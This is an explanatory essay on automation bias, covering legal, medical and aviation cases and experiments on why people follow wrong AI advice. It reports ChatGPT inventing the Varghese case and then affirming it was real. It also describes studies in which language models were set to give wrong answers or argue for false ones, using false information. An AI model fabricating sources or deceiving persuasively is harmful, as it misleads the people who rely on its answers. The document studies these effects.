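# Why people accept AI recommendations they suspect are wrong

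## Checking a recommendation and accepting it are different acts

Automated systems recommend diagnoses, flag suspect luggage, advise pilots and draft legal briefs, and in many of these settings a person makes the final decision. This reviewer can accept a recommendation by acting on it, or override it and act on their own judgment. The review is meant to catch the system's mistakes, but it often fails to, even when evidence against a recommendation is easy to find. Psychologists call the tendency to follow automated advice against available evidence automation bias. They first described it in aviation and later found it in medicine. Some reviewers accept recommendations without checking them, while others check, or notice that something doesn't fit, and accept anyway.

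A lawsuit in New York shows the second kind of reviewer in unusual detail. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury, Avianca argued that he had sued too late, and his lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to find precedents against that argument. One of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, was a decision ChatGPT had made up. Judge Castel wrote in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) that Schwartz testified he had looked for the full text of *Varghese* and "couldn't find it". Schwartz submitted the case to the court anyway, though his testimony leaves open whether the failed search came before the first brief or before a later affidavit. He said he thought the case might be unpublished or difficult to access. At some point he also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and it replied that it was.

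Schwartz swore that he could not imagine a chatbot inventing whole cases. Castel did not believe him, and found that Schwartz had been aware of a high probability that the case did not exist and had consciously avoided confirming it. Both accounts fit the same actions, since either way Schwartz searched, found nothing and filed. They differ only in what he was thinking, but that difference matters a good deal for preventing a repeat. Someone who cannot conceive of the error needs to learn that chatbots fabricate, while someone who suspects it and files anyway needs a different remedy.

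### Four places where a review can fail

To reject a wrong recommendation, a reviewer has to look at other evidence, take it in, suspect that the recommendation is wrong, and override it. Checking means looking at other evidence to test the recommendation; many studies call this monitoring or verification. Suspicion means thinking that this particular recommendation may be wrong, without knowing that it is. If the reviewer fails at any of the four steps, they accept the wrong recommendation.

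In the Mata case, Peter LoDuca signed the brief because his colleague Schwartz could not practice in that court. LoDuca read it for style and grammar but opened none of the cases it cited. He was relying on a colleague of more than twenty-five years rather than a chatbot, but he missed the invented cases just as easily.

Failures to take in evidence are harder to spot, because people can look at a display while their attention is elsewhere. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew et al., 2019) describes two unsuccessful attempts to stop people from missing automation failures by moving the automated task to the center of the screen. A reviewer who has read the evidence correctly may still suspect nothing, since nearly every oddity has some innocent explanation. Schwartz says this is what happened to him.

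GBH's *when technology and patient care collide* (2016) recounts how Brooke Levitt, a nurse in San Francisco, doubted a prescription in the hospital's system that called for her to give a 16-year-old boy 39 antibiotic pills. She thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy, and instead scanned the barcode on the first pill, which confirmed the figure of 39. She wondered whether the boy was on some research program, and gave him the pills. Hours later he had a seizure and stopped breathing, though he survived. Like Schwartz's question to ChatGPT, the scan looked like a check but only repeated what was in doubt, in this case the intended dose.

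There is some experimental evidence that people can interpret a case correctly and still follow wrong advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes trainee radiologists who graded breast images on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a finding looks, and separately chose what to do with the patient. Among cases where the AI estimate was wrong and the trainee had graded the image correctly, the trainee still changed the plan to follow the AI in 19.4%. The opposite mismatch, a wrong grade with the right plan, occurred in 4.3% of evaluations. The trainees who graded correctly but followed the AI had evidently understood the image, though a correct grade does not prove that they doubted the AI's estimate.

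Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a nurse, Adam Hart, who managed all four steps. The charge nurse responded to an AI alert for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, by telling Hart to start a patient on intravenous fluids. Hart examined the woman, saw a dialysis catheter, realized that her kidneys could not handle the fluid, and refused, even after the charge nurse told him to do it anyway. A physician overheard and ordered a drug instead. Hart had to defy a superior to override the system, so this step can carry risks of its own.

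The steps need not come in a fixed order. Levitt's doubt came from the number itself and prompted the scan. But a reviewer generally needs to complete all the steps, so modest failure rates compound. Suppose a reviewer completes each step 80% of the time, given success at the previous one. The chance of rejecting a wrong recommendation is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. If the reviewer is forced to look every time, that chance rises only to 51%. The numbers are invented, but they suggest why a rule that makes people open the evidence can help less than expected.

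They also suggest caution in reading results that report only the final decision. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct grades fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Those figures don't show at which step the radiologists went wrong.

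### What the terms mean

Psychologists distinguish two errors that automation can cause. A commission error is doing something wrong because the system recommended it. For example, pilots in a simulator followed an automated checklist and shut down the engine that was not on fire. An omission error is failing to act because the system gave no warning.

Skitka's NASA report, *Automation*, describes an experiment in which students steered a symbol with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. An automated aid announced events and told them which button to press. The students knew that the gauges were always right and that the aid could be wrong. Six times the aid failed to announce a real event, and six times it gave an instruction that the other instruments contradicted. When the aid missed an event, Skitka counted an omission error only if the student did nothing, because even a wrong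 button press showed awareness of the event. Any response that matched a false instruction counted as a commission error, and students averaged 3.92 of these out of six. The commission score doesn't distinguish students who ignored the gauges from students who read them and obeyed the aid anyway.

Complacency means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants, where reliability is the share of its recommendations that are correct. Someone who rarely checks a system that almost never errs may therefore be using their attention well. Some researchers infer complacency only after someone misses an error, which Merritt and colleagues find somewhat circular because it defines the behavior by its result. The alternative is to compare how often people check with how often they ideally would.

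*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes automation bias as weak when a person follows advice without consulting readily accessible contrary evidence, and strong when the person follows it while aware of that evidence. The paper treats the strong form as a surrender of the person's own judgment. In that form, the failure occurs at some point after the person has taken in the evidence. Someone who looks at the evidence but takes nothing in doesn't fit either definition well. Both forms require that contrary evidence be available, so a pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction shows automation bias only if something available, such as the instruments, contradicts it.

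Trust is an attitude, so it differs from the acts of checking and accepting a recommendation. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) uses the standard definition of trust as the attitude that a system will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is. Trust and acceptance don't always occur together, since people sometimes have to rely on a system they don't much trust.

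### How researchers measure each step

Researchers can observe checking directly. If an interface puts the evidence behind a button, software can log who pressed it, and if the evidence is already on the screen, researchers can track eye movements. Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) used both methods in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*. They had 56 medical students and doctors judge 24 chest X-rays for fluid around the lungs, with an AI recommendation that was wrong on six of them. Eye-tracking glasses recorded how often each person's gaze moved between the recommendation and the X-ray, and how long it stayed on the X-ray. Half of the participants could also open a card that showed them which part of the image to inspect. When the AI was wrong, people with access to the card looked back and forth more and spent longer on the image. The card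 did not simply make them accept more recommendations, so counting only acceptances would have missed most of what changed.

Gaze data don't show what people took in from the evidence they looked at. One way to find out is to have them record their own interpretation of the evidence separately from their decision, as the breast-imaging trainees did.

Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire. Kohn and colleagues warn that occasional ratings reduce a shifting, context-dependent attitude to a single number. Researchers can also infer trust from behavior, but if they infer it from acceptance, they can't then test whether trust causes acceptance. A general rating of the system also fails to capture suspicion, which concerns one recommendation at a time.

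Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, came closer by asking about each recommendation separately. Their 68 clinicians, mostly nurses, read 21 short fictional cases. For each case, they accepted or rejected an AI recommendation and rated their trust in it before learning whether it was right. They rated the wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower than the right ones on a seven-point scale, but still accepted half of the wrong ones (374 of 748). One of the three rating questions asked how likely they were to act on the advice, so the rating doesn't measure trust alone. The AI was also wrong in 11 of the 21 cases, which makes it unlike a tool in daily use.

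Acceptance is easy to count and easy to misread. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found that experimenters often report the agreement fraction, the share of decisions in which people go along with the AI, or the switch fraction, the share in which they change their answer after seeing its advice. Neither takes account of whether the advice was any good. Imagine a system that answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right:

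| Reviewer | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Overall acceptance | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discerning | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% | 100 |
| Rejects one in ten at random | 81 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 90% | 82 |
| Accepts everything | 90 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 100% | 90 |

The discerning reviewer and the random one have the same acceptance rate, but the random one can't tell right advice from wrong. The random reviewer also does worse than the one who accepts everything, so a manager who demanded more rejections and got them without better judgment would have made matters worse. For the clinicians in Choudhury and colleagues' study, overall acceptance works out to 66%, but they accepted 84% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice.

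Even with this split, agreement doesn't show that the advice had any effect, because people often would have given the same answer without it. Most experimenters therefore ask for an answer, show the advice, and ask again, as in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts the informative cases into four outcomes. A person who starts out right and gets wrong advice can hold firm (correct self-reliance) or switch (over-reliance). A person who starts out wrong and gets right advice can switch (correct AI reliance) or hold firm (incorrect self-reliance). *Beyond AI advice* (2026) likewise counts acceptance only where person and system first disagreed. Where nobody recorded a first answer, it estimates the disagreement from a control group that worked without AI. The two-answer design is clean, but participants have already done much of the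 checking by the time they see the advice, whereas many reviewers at work see the recommendation first.

People also reject good advice. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount or override an algorithm's advice, often after seeing it make a mistake, even when the algorithm outperforms human judgment. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with AI partners did not use 3.9% of the correct help available to them, while wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started with the right answer. The clinicians more often made the opposite error, accepting half of the wrong advice and rejecting about a sixth of the right advice. Which error is more common evidently depends on the setting. In both cases, the underlying problem is that people don't reliably tell right advice from wrong, and accepting too much is one form of that problem.

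### Five explanations

People may accept recommendations that they had the means, and sometimes the inclination, to doubt for several reasons. They may be saving effort by using the recommendation in place of their own search. They may trust the system more than its record justifies, and so give too little weight to contrary evidence. They may look at the evidence without taking it in, and sincerely believe that they have checked. Or they may have weighed the effort of checking against the likely harm of an error and reasonably decided to go ahead, in which case a sensible policy will still produce some wrong acceptances. Finally, some reviewers see that the evidence conflicts with the recommendation and knowingly defer to the system.

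## Accepting advice as a way to save effort

Checking a recommendation takes time and attention, while accepting it takes almost none. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, two psychologists who did much of the early work on automation bias, based their explanation on this difference. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) defined the bias as errors that result from using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut that usually gives a good enough answer. A pilot who takes this shortcut reads the computer's message instead of the instruments, and so may never discover that the two conflict.

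Social psychologists describe people as cognitive misers, who spend as little mental effort on a decision as they can. Jovchevski and colleagues explain that Skitka's group drew on this idea to argue that automation bias comes from limits on how people process information rather than a belief in the computer's authority. In *Automation bias and errors*, Skitka (2000) wrote of a general tendency to "travel the road of least cognitive effort", which automated aids can encourage. Social loafing, the tendency to work less hard in a group than alone, may also play a part. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) suggests that people loaf in the same way when a computer is part of the team.

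The explanation is attractive because one mechanism accounts for several behaviors. Someone who has stopped scanning the instruments will miss a problem that the computer misses, and will also follow a false instruction that the instrument readings contradict. It also explains how people can know that a system makes mistakes and still follow it when it is wrong, since knowing in general that the computer is fallible doesn't make anyone look at a particular gauge at a particular moment.

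### Engine fires in the simulator

Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, had pilots deal with an engine fire in a flight simulator. Some used a traditional paper checklist. Others used an electronic one that sensed the state of the aircraft and advised them to shut down the engine that was not on fire, although other cockpit indicators contradicted this advice. Of the pilots with the electronic checklist, 75% shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those with paper. The automated advice tripled the error rate, though the errors in the paper group show that the instruments can't have been easy to interpret.

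A later simulation came closer to showing what the pilots were thinking. During a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, a warning display falsely announced an engine fire. While preparing for the flight, the pilots had been reminded that five other indicators would show a real fire. Aviation Today reports that nearly all of them shut the engine down. On a questionnaire afterward, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

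These pilots knew the rule, so a mental shortcut explains what they did better than ignorance does, though not perfectly. A pilot who sees signs of a fire feels pressure to act fast and has less time to think than someone answering a questionnaire.

### Five studies for NASA

Skitka tested the idea further in five NASA-funded experiments on students. The first used the joystick task described earlier, but gave only half of the 80 students the automated aid. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Both groups had the gauges in front of them throughout, so the aided students had evidently stopped watching the gauges closely.

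The students who used the aid underestimated its accuracy, guessing about 82% when it was actually 94%, yet they usually obeyed it even when the gauges contradicted it. Excessive trust therefore doesn't explain their obedience very well. Obeying the aid also worked as a shortcut. Over all 100 events, the aided students responded correctly to about 89 and the others to about 84.

Other results from the same experiment fit this explanation less well. The aided students didn't report putting in less effort than the others, and they didn't steer any better, so any attention they saved on the gauges had no visible use elsewhere. They also don't seem to have been overwhelmed, since students who found the task easy tended to make more commission errors. Students who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility for the task also tended to make more of these errors (a correlation of 0.66). People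 may save effort partly because they regard checking as someone else's job.

In the second experiment, Skitka tested four remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Skitka told one group that they could check the aid's instructions and told a second group that they must. A third group got the order to check and a lesson on omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction. The lesson reduced commission errors to 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 among students told only that they could check. The order to check, the "Verify" prompt and working in pairs made no reliable difference, and nothing reduced omission errors.

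Someone trying to save effort would understandably ignore the word "Verify", which doesn't make checking any easier and which people soon stop noticing. The lesson may have worked by giving students a reason to think that checking would be worth the effort, but they still followed more than two in five of the false instructions. Working in pairs didn't help, but the second student also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, so a colleague with nothing to do except check might still help.

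In the last three experiments, Skitka tested whether people who make commission errors fail to look at the other evidence, or look at it and discount it. Students read scenarios in which a computer and a set of gauges disagreed about an aircraft engine, a car or a nuclear reactor. They repeatedly chose which to follow, knowing how reliable each was. For example, the computer might be right 50% of the time and the gauges 80%. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average scores were 0.01, −0.01 and 0.04. In the aircraft scenario, students generally followed the more reliable source.

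When students no longer had to search for the conflicting evidence, the bias toward the computer disappeared. Skitka concluded that people in the earlier experiments had cut their search short rather than seen the gauges and dismissed them. This is probably the best evidence for the effort account, but the scenarios also removed the joystick task and the time pressure, and they supplied reliability figures that reviewers seldom have. The bias also disappeared only on average. In the aircraft scenario, students clustered around two scores, one equivalent to siding with the computer in 12 of 18 choices and the other to siding with the gauges in 12 of 18.

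In the scenarios, students also tended to act when one source indicated action and the other indicated doing nothing. In the reactor scenario, they followed the computer in about 68% of choices when only the computer indicated a shutdown, and the gauges in about 69% when only the gauges did. Automated aids usually recommend action, so some commission errors that look like deference to a computer may instead come from a preference for acting.

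Skitka's conclusion doesn't apply to everyone who accepts wrong advice. The trainee radiologists who graded an image correctly and then followed a wrong AI estimate can't have skipped the evidence altogether. Skitka's group came to think that effort matters more in some settings than in others. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, the group found that believing computers are superior strongly predicted compliance when all the information was easy to see, but only weakly when finding the information took effort.

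### Cognitive surrender

Chatbots let people save effort by accepting an answer to nearly any question. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) argue that people now do this in place of reasoning. They call it cognitive surrender, which means adopting the machine's answer without evaluating it. They distinguish it from offloading, in which a person hands a defined task to a tool, such as a calculator, but keeps thinking.

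In the first experiment, 359 people each solved seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which have a wrong answer that springs to mind. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people think of 10 cents as the price of the ball, but it is 5 cents. Of the participants, 238 could consult a chatbot on the screen. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short rationale.

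People with access to a chatbot opened the chat on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. People without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while those with one solved 71.0% when it was set to answer correctly and 31.5% when it was set to answer incorrectly. Access also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

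The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence. The wrong advice was always the intuitive answer, and people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong, so many who followed the advice would have made the same mistake unaided. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure. This drop of about 14 points covers all the puzzles with a faulty chatbot, including those where people didn't open the chat. If the chatbot made no difference on those, it lowered accuracy by about 27 points on the rest, which is still a large effect.

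It is harder to tell whether this amounts to surrender, because the experiment recorded people's answers but not their thinking. Someone who considered the rationale and found it convincing looks the same in the data as someone who just copied the number.

If people are cognitive misers, those who dislike thinking should follow the chatbot more, and everyone should follow it more when thinking takes more effort. The evidence for the first prediction is mixed. In the first experiment, people who scored high on "need for cognition", a questionnaire about enjoying mental effort, opened the chat less often. But once they had opened it, they were not reliably less likely to follow its advice. The second experiment also found no reliable effect on whether people followed the advice.

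The second prediction failed. In that experiment, Shaw and Nave expected people to rely on the chatbot more under time pressure, and gave about half of the 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. Those participants opened the chatbot on 50% of puzzles, compared with 54% for people with unlimited time, and followed wrong advice about as often (72% compared with 75%). One possible reason is that asking a chatbot also takes time, so the deadline made it harder both to ask and to solve the puzzle alone. A reviewer whose screen already shows the recommendation can accept it without spending time asking.

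### Giving up "I don't know"

A person who doubts an answer and can't check it can also decline to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know*", studied how AI advice affects that choice in five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that online text seldom mentions so that the language model would almost always get them wrong.

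In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could ask the AI declined 6%. The live AI sometimes failed to respond, so Marcoccia and colleagues repeated the experiment on 310 new people with prepared wrong answers. This time the shares were 44% and 3%. Both figures include blanks and random typing as well as explicit admissions of not knowing.

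Across the experiments that measured correctness, when no money was at stake, people with access to the AI got 9.2% of the questions right, compared with 27.5% for people without it. Some people with access must therefore have given up answers that they knew or could have worked out. People with access were also much more confident, rating their certainty at 76 out of 100 on average, compared with 30 for people without it.

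A wish to save effort can't by itself explain why people preferred a doubtful answer to none, because leaving a hard question blank would have taken the least effort. People with access to the AI instead asked it about five of the six questions, on average, and then typed in an answer. They did avoid the work of judging whether the answer was any good. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide that they know enough to respond. They leave open whether this happens because people trust the AI, because having an answer makes committing to one seem to have less of a downside, or because fluency suppresses the uncertainty that would otherwise make them pause.

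Their questions also differ from the engine-fire simulations because the pilots had contrary evidence on the instrument panel, whereas someone who has forgotten a film has nothing at hand to check. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether anyone looked for the answer elsewhere.

### What accountability and pay change

If people accept wrong advice because checking it is too much trouble, then giving them a reason to check, such as having to answer for their decisions, should stop them. None of Skitka's five NASA studies tested this, but other experiments did, with mixed results.

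Mosier and colleagues found that making airline pilots accountable for their performance in a simulator had no significant effect, but pilots who said they *felt* accountable did behave differently. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports parallel studies of students and pilots in which those who felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors. But careful people may be more inclined both to check and to feel responsible, so this doesn't show that feeling accountable causes the checking.

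Students have responded better than pilots to accountability imposed by experimenters. Marcoccia and colleagues cite an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which holding people accountable for accuracy reduced their commission errors. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a simulated combat task in which 52 students identified targets with an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more mistakes, unless they were held accountable. Accountability thus removed the extra errors that came with the worse aid, though students may still have made some errors by following it. Pilots may have reacted less than students because they already answer for their flying, so an experimenter's demand adds little.

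Paying people for correct answers is a more direct test. In their third experiment, with 450 people, Shaw and Nave gave one group 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and told them after every puzzle whether they were right. These people still accepted most of the wrong advice, but they rejected it 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for people who had neither pay nor feedback. They also followed right advice slightly more often, so they were better at telling right advice from wrong.

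The experiment combined pay and feedback, so it can't show which of them helped. Pay gives people a reason to think harder, whereas people who learn from feedback that the chatbot has just misled them might reject its advice without thinking any harder about the puzzle.

Marcoccia and colleagues offered money but gave no feedback. In three experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and gained or lost nothing if they declined to answer. The table gives the share of questions in each category, first without money at stake and then with it.

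| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment rule stated once (812 people) | 17% to 21% | 1% to 2% | 28% to 33% | 10% to 17% |
| Reminder at every question (843 people) | 32% to 41% | 2% to 8% | 28% to 27% | 11% to 16% |
| Reminder, and AI advice shown automatically (853 people) | 35% to 39% | 1% to 7% | 27% to 27% | 7% to 14% |

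Money made people somewhat less reliant on the AI. They requested advice less often where it was optional, and they got more answers right in all three experiments. When the experimenters reminded them of the payment rule at every question, they also declined to answer a little more often, but still far less often than people without AI. They could have avoided any loss, with no effort, by leaving every box blank. In the experiment with reminders and optional advice, the average person with AI access would have lost about 36 cents over six questions, compared with about 3 cents for the average person without it.

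Defenders of the effort account can argue that 10 or 20 cents is too little to make people think. This is more plausible for the film questions, where thinking harder often can't recover a detail that someone never noticed, than for the puzzles. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, each person also solved one puzzle without the chatbot. Those with pay and feedback got it right 64.2% of the time and the others 42.4%, so the incentives were evidently enough to improve people's reasoning. When the chatbot was wrong, people with pay and feedback were right 45.5% of the time and the others 30.7%. Wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy by about 19 points in the group with incentives and about 12 points in the group without them, so the incentives did not reduce the harm it did.

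The effort account can explain this, but only if trust in the chatbot is also part of the explanation. Someone who believes the chatbot is probably right has little to gain from working out the puzzle, even at 20 cents an answer, while someone without a chatbot has to work it out to earn anything. On this reading, people save effort where they expect the advice to be good, so how much they check depends on how much they trust the system.

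## Accepting advice because the system is trusted too much

Someone who trusts a system has less reason to check it, which does little harm as long as the system is reliable. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to step in. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, use the accident as an example of people trusting automation when they shouldn't. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) call this overreliance misuse, as opposed to disuse, which is rejecting automation that works.

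People who trust a system too much may accept wrong advice because they check it less. In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992), people running a simulated pasteurization plant monitored its automatic controllers more often when they distrusted them.

People who trust a system too much may also check its advice, read the evidence correctly, and then give that evidence too little weight. Suppose a reviewer is choosing between two diagnoses, reads scans correctly 80% of the time, and believes the system is right 99% of the time. If the reviewer's reading and the system disagree, and their errors are independent, the reviewer should conclude that the system is right with a probability of (0.99 × 0.2) / (0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.8), or about 96%. But if the system is actually right only 70% of the time, the probability is (0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8),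 or about 37%, and the reviewer should have gone with the scan. The reviewer's reasoning was sound, but it started from too high an estimate of the system's reliability. This could explain why the trainee radiologists who graded an image correctly followed the AI anyway, which is harder to explain by a wish to save effort.

The evidence on monitoring is more mixed. Lee and See review experiments in which people, including experienced pilots, often missed failures of highly reliable automation while doing other tasks. People who only had to watch the automation caught almost every failure. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) also finds that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Trust may influence what busy people neglect, but it doesn't seem to keep people from noticing failures when they have time to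 look.

### Where trust comes from

Lee and See argue that people's general disposition to trust or distrust matters most when they know little about a system. Trusting people do not always miss more errors. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency toward automation detected 53.4% of the automation's failures, compared with 18.7% for low scorers. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do, though they say this needs more research.

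People also learn about a system from its reputation. False alarms normally make people respond more slowly to warnings, but Lee and See cite an experiment in which gossip that understated the rate of false alarms counteracted this effect. A system's appearance can also matter. Pilots were more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when it included detailed pictures.

Experience can correct these first impressions, but slowly. In Lee's simulated plant, a fault continued to affect trust over several later trials. Trust also affects what people learn from experience. People who distrust a system may not use it, so they never find out that it works. People who trust it highly may watch it less, so their trust can keep growing even if it occasionally fails.

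Trust between people often starts with predictable behavior and only later becomes faith, a general judgment that the other person can be relied on. Lee and See report that trust in machines can develop in the opposite order. When experimenters gave people a written description of an automated system's purpose, people had faith in the system early on and only later came to trust it for being dependable and predictable. A new system usually has a stated purpose but no track record, so people often have only the purpose to judge it by.

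Since misuse and disuse both cause problems, Lee and See advise designers to aim for "appropriate trust, not greater trust", meaning trust that matches what the system can do. They recommend showing people how the system has performed, revealing its intermediate results, and training people in how reliable it is. They also suggest that a simpler system may sometimes be better than a more capable but more complicated one, if people can understand the simpler one well enough to know when to rely on it.

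### Trusting the system more than oneself

Lee and Moray (1992) proposed that people choose between automatic and manual control by comparing their trust in the automation with their confidence in doing the task themselves. Someone with modest trust in a system may therefore still follow it if they have even less confidence in their own judgment.

Lee tested this in the pasteurization plant, where people could switch three controllers between manual and automatic. A statistical model based on their trust, self-confidence and individual biases explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how much they used the automatic controllers. Some of that fit probably reflects habit, since Lee and See note that people's reliance on automation has inertia.

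Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, tested the idea on a larger group of about 150 students. The students dispatched trucks as the trucks filled with packages, while also matching package codes. They tried the task with and without an aid that signaled when a truck was full and was right 86% of the time, then twice chose whether to have the aid on. Students who never chose it trusted it less than the others did, but self-confidence, not trust, distinguished those who chose it once from those who chose it both times. The gap between self-confidence and trust was largest among students who never chose the aid. However, Patton asked for these ratings after the students had chosen, so some may have adjusted their opinions to fit their choices.

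In Patton's second experiment, 50 people had to work out which of several ships on a screen was hostile. They succeeded 26% of the time alone and 43% of the time with an automated aid. Those who trusted the aid more than themselves tended to use it more, but the correlation was small (0.27) and just missed statistical significance. People who did worse alone were no more likely to use the aid (the correlation between solo performance and use was 0.007). In the third experiment, automation use was again related to the difference between trust and self-confidence, and to how demanding people found the task.

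People's self-confidence can be as badly calibrated as their trust. Patton's students did worse on the harder version of the truck task but were not reliably less confident. Lee and See mention a study where people had more confidence in themselves than in an automated system that was based on their own behavior and so performed exactly as well. A reviewer who knows exactly how reliable a system is can therefore still accept too much of its advice by underrating their own judgment, or too little by overrating it.

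These experiments mostly concern whether people switch automation on, which is different from whether they accept a particular recommendation. When an aid is always present, Patton finds that trust ratings correlate only weakly with how often people follow it. The students in Skitka's study followed an aid's advice although they underestimated its accuracy.

### Assistants that were always wrong

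*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examines whether people can learn how far to trust a chatbot. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The advisor was usually a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer as effectively as possible, using false information if necessary. Jones and colleagues warned participants that the advisor might not always be correct.

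The advisor established a track record in the first four discussions by arguing for the right answer in all four, in two, or in none. On the fifth question it always disagreed with the participant, and Jones and colleagues recorded whether the participant switched to its answer. Some participants saw the correct answer after each discussion, and others never did.

In the first two experiments, with 123 and 128 students, the final question was one on which the participant felt very unsure. The third, with 420 students, made persuasion harder by ending with the question that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so the assistant always argued for a wrong answer. Some of these students had no conversation and saw only a one-line statement of the assistant's answer. The fourth, with 263 decision-makers from an online panel, compared language models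 with human advisors on questions that people had answered confidently, whether rightly or wrongly. The table shows how often people switched to the advisor's answer on the final question, depending on the advisor's record on the first four questions.

| Experiment | Saw correct answers | Always right | Half right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI conversation, unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
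| 2: AI conversation, unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: AI conversation, confidently right | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3: AI conversation, confidently right | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
| 3: one-line AI answer, confidently right | Yes | 25% | Not tested | 6% |
| 3: one-line AI answer, confidently right | No | 19% | Not tested | 16% |
| 4: AI conversation, confident | Yes | 90% | 55% | Not tested |
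| 4: human conversation, confident | Yes | 51% | 45% | Not tested |

People learned to follow reliable assistants more than unreliable ones only when they saw the correct answers. In the third experiment's conversations, students who saw the answers followed the assistant that had always been right 67% of the time and the one that had always been wrong 21% of the time. Students who didn't see the answers followed them 38% and 48% of the time, respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. Jones and colleagues randomly assigned which students saw the answers in this experiment, so differences between the two groups of students are unlikely to explain the result.

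Even with feedback, people didn't always calibrate their trust well. In the first experiment, 61% of people adopted the assistant's next answer just after watching it get four out of four wrong. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance, because they were so unsure of their own answers. But there were only two options, so anyone who had concluded that the assistant was always wrong could have picked the answer it argued against.

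These people knew that the assistant was unreliable. On average, they rated their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at 2.5 out of 7. Lee and Moray's comparison may explain why they followed it anyway. They had little trust in the assistant, but they had started with only about 21% confidence in their own answer. In the third experiment, where people were almost certain of their answer, the same kind of record cut the assistant's success rate to 21%.

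### Why trust started high

Most people accepted the assistant's advice from the start, although Jones and colleagues had expected them to distrust it until it had proved itself. In the fourth experiment, participants switched to the AI's answer in 83% of disagreements on the first question, compared with 50% for a human advisor. After the AI had given four correct answers, they switched 90% of the time, which was not a significant increase. After it had got only two out of four right, the rate fell to 55%.

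A good record probably did earn the assistant some trust. It was usually arguing for the right answer on the questions behind the 83% figure, but was right only half the time on the final question. When Jones and colleagues compared questions on which it was equally likely to be right, its success at persuading people rose from 74% before it had a record to 90% afterwards, so most of the acceptance was there from the start.

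This resembles the early faith that Lee and See describe, and participants may have brought it from using other chatbots. In the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues didn't tell people whether their advisor was a person or a machine, but 94% of those who talked to the AI guessed correctly.

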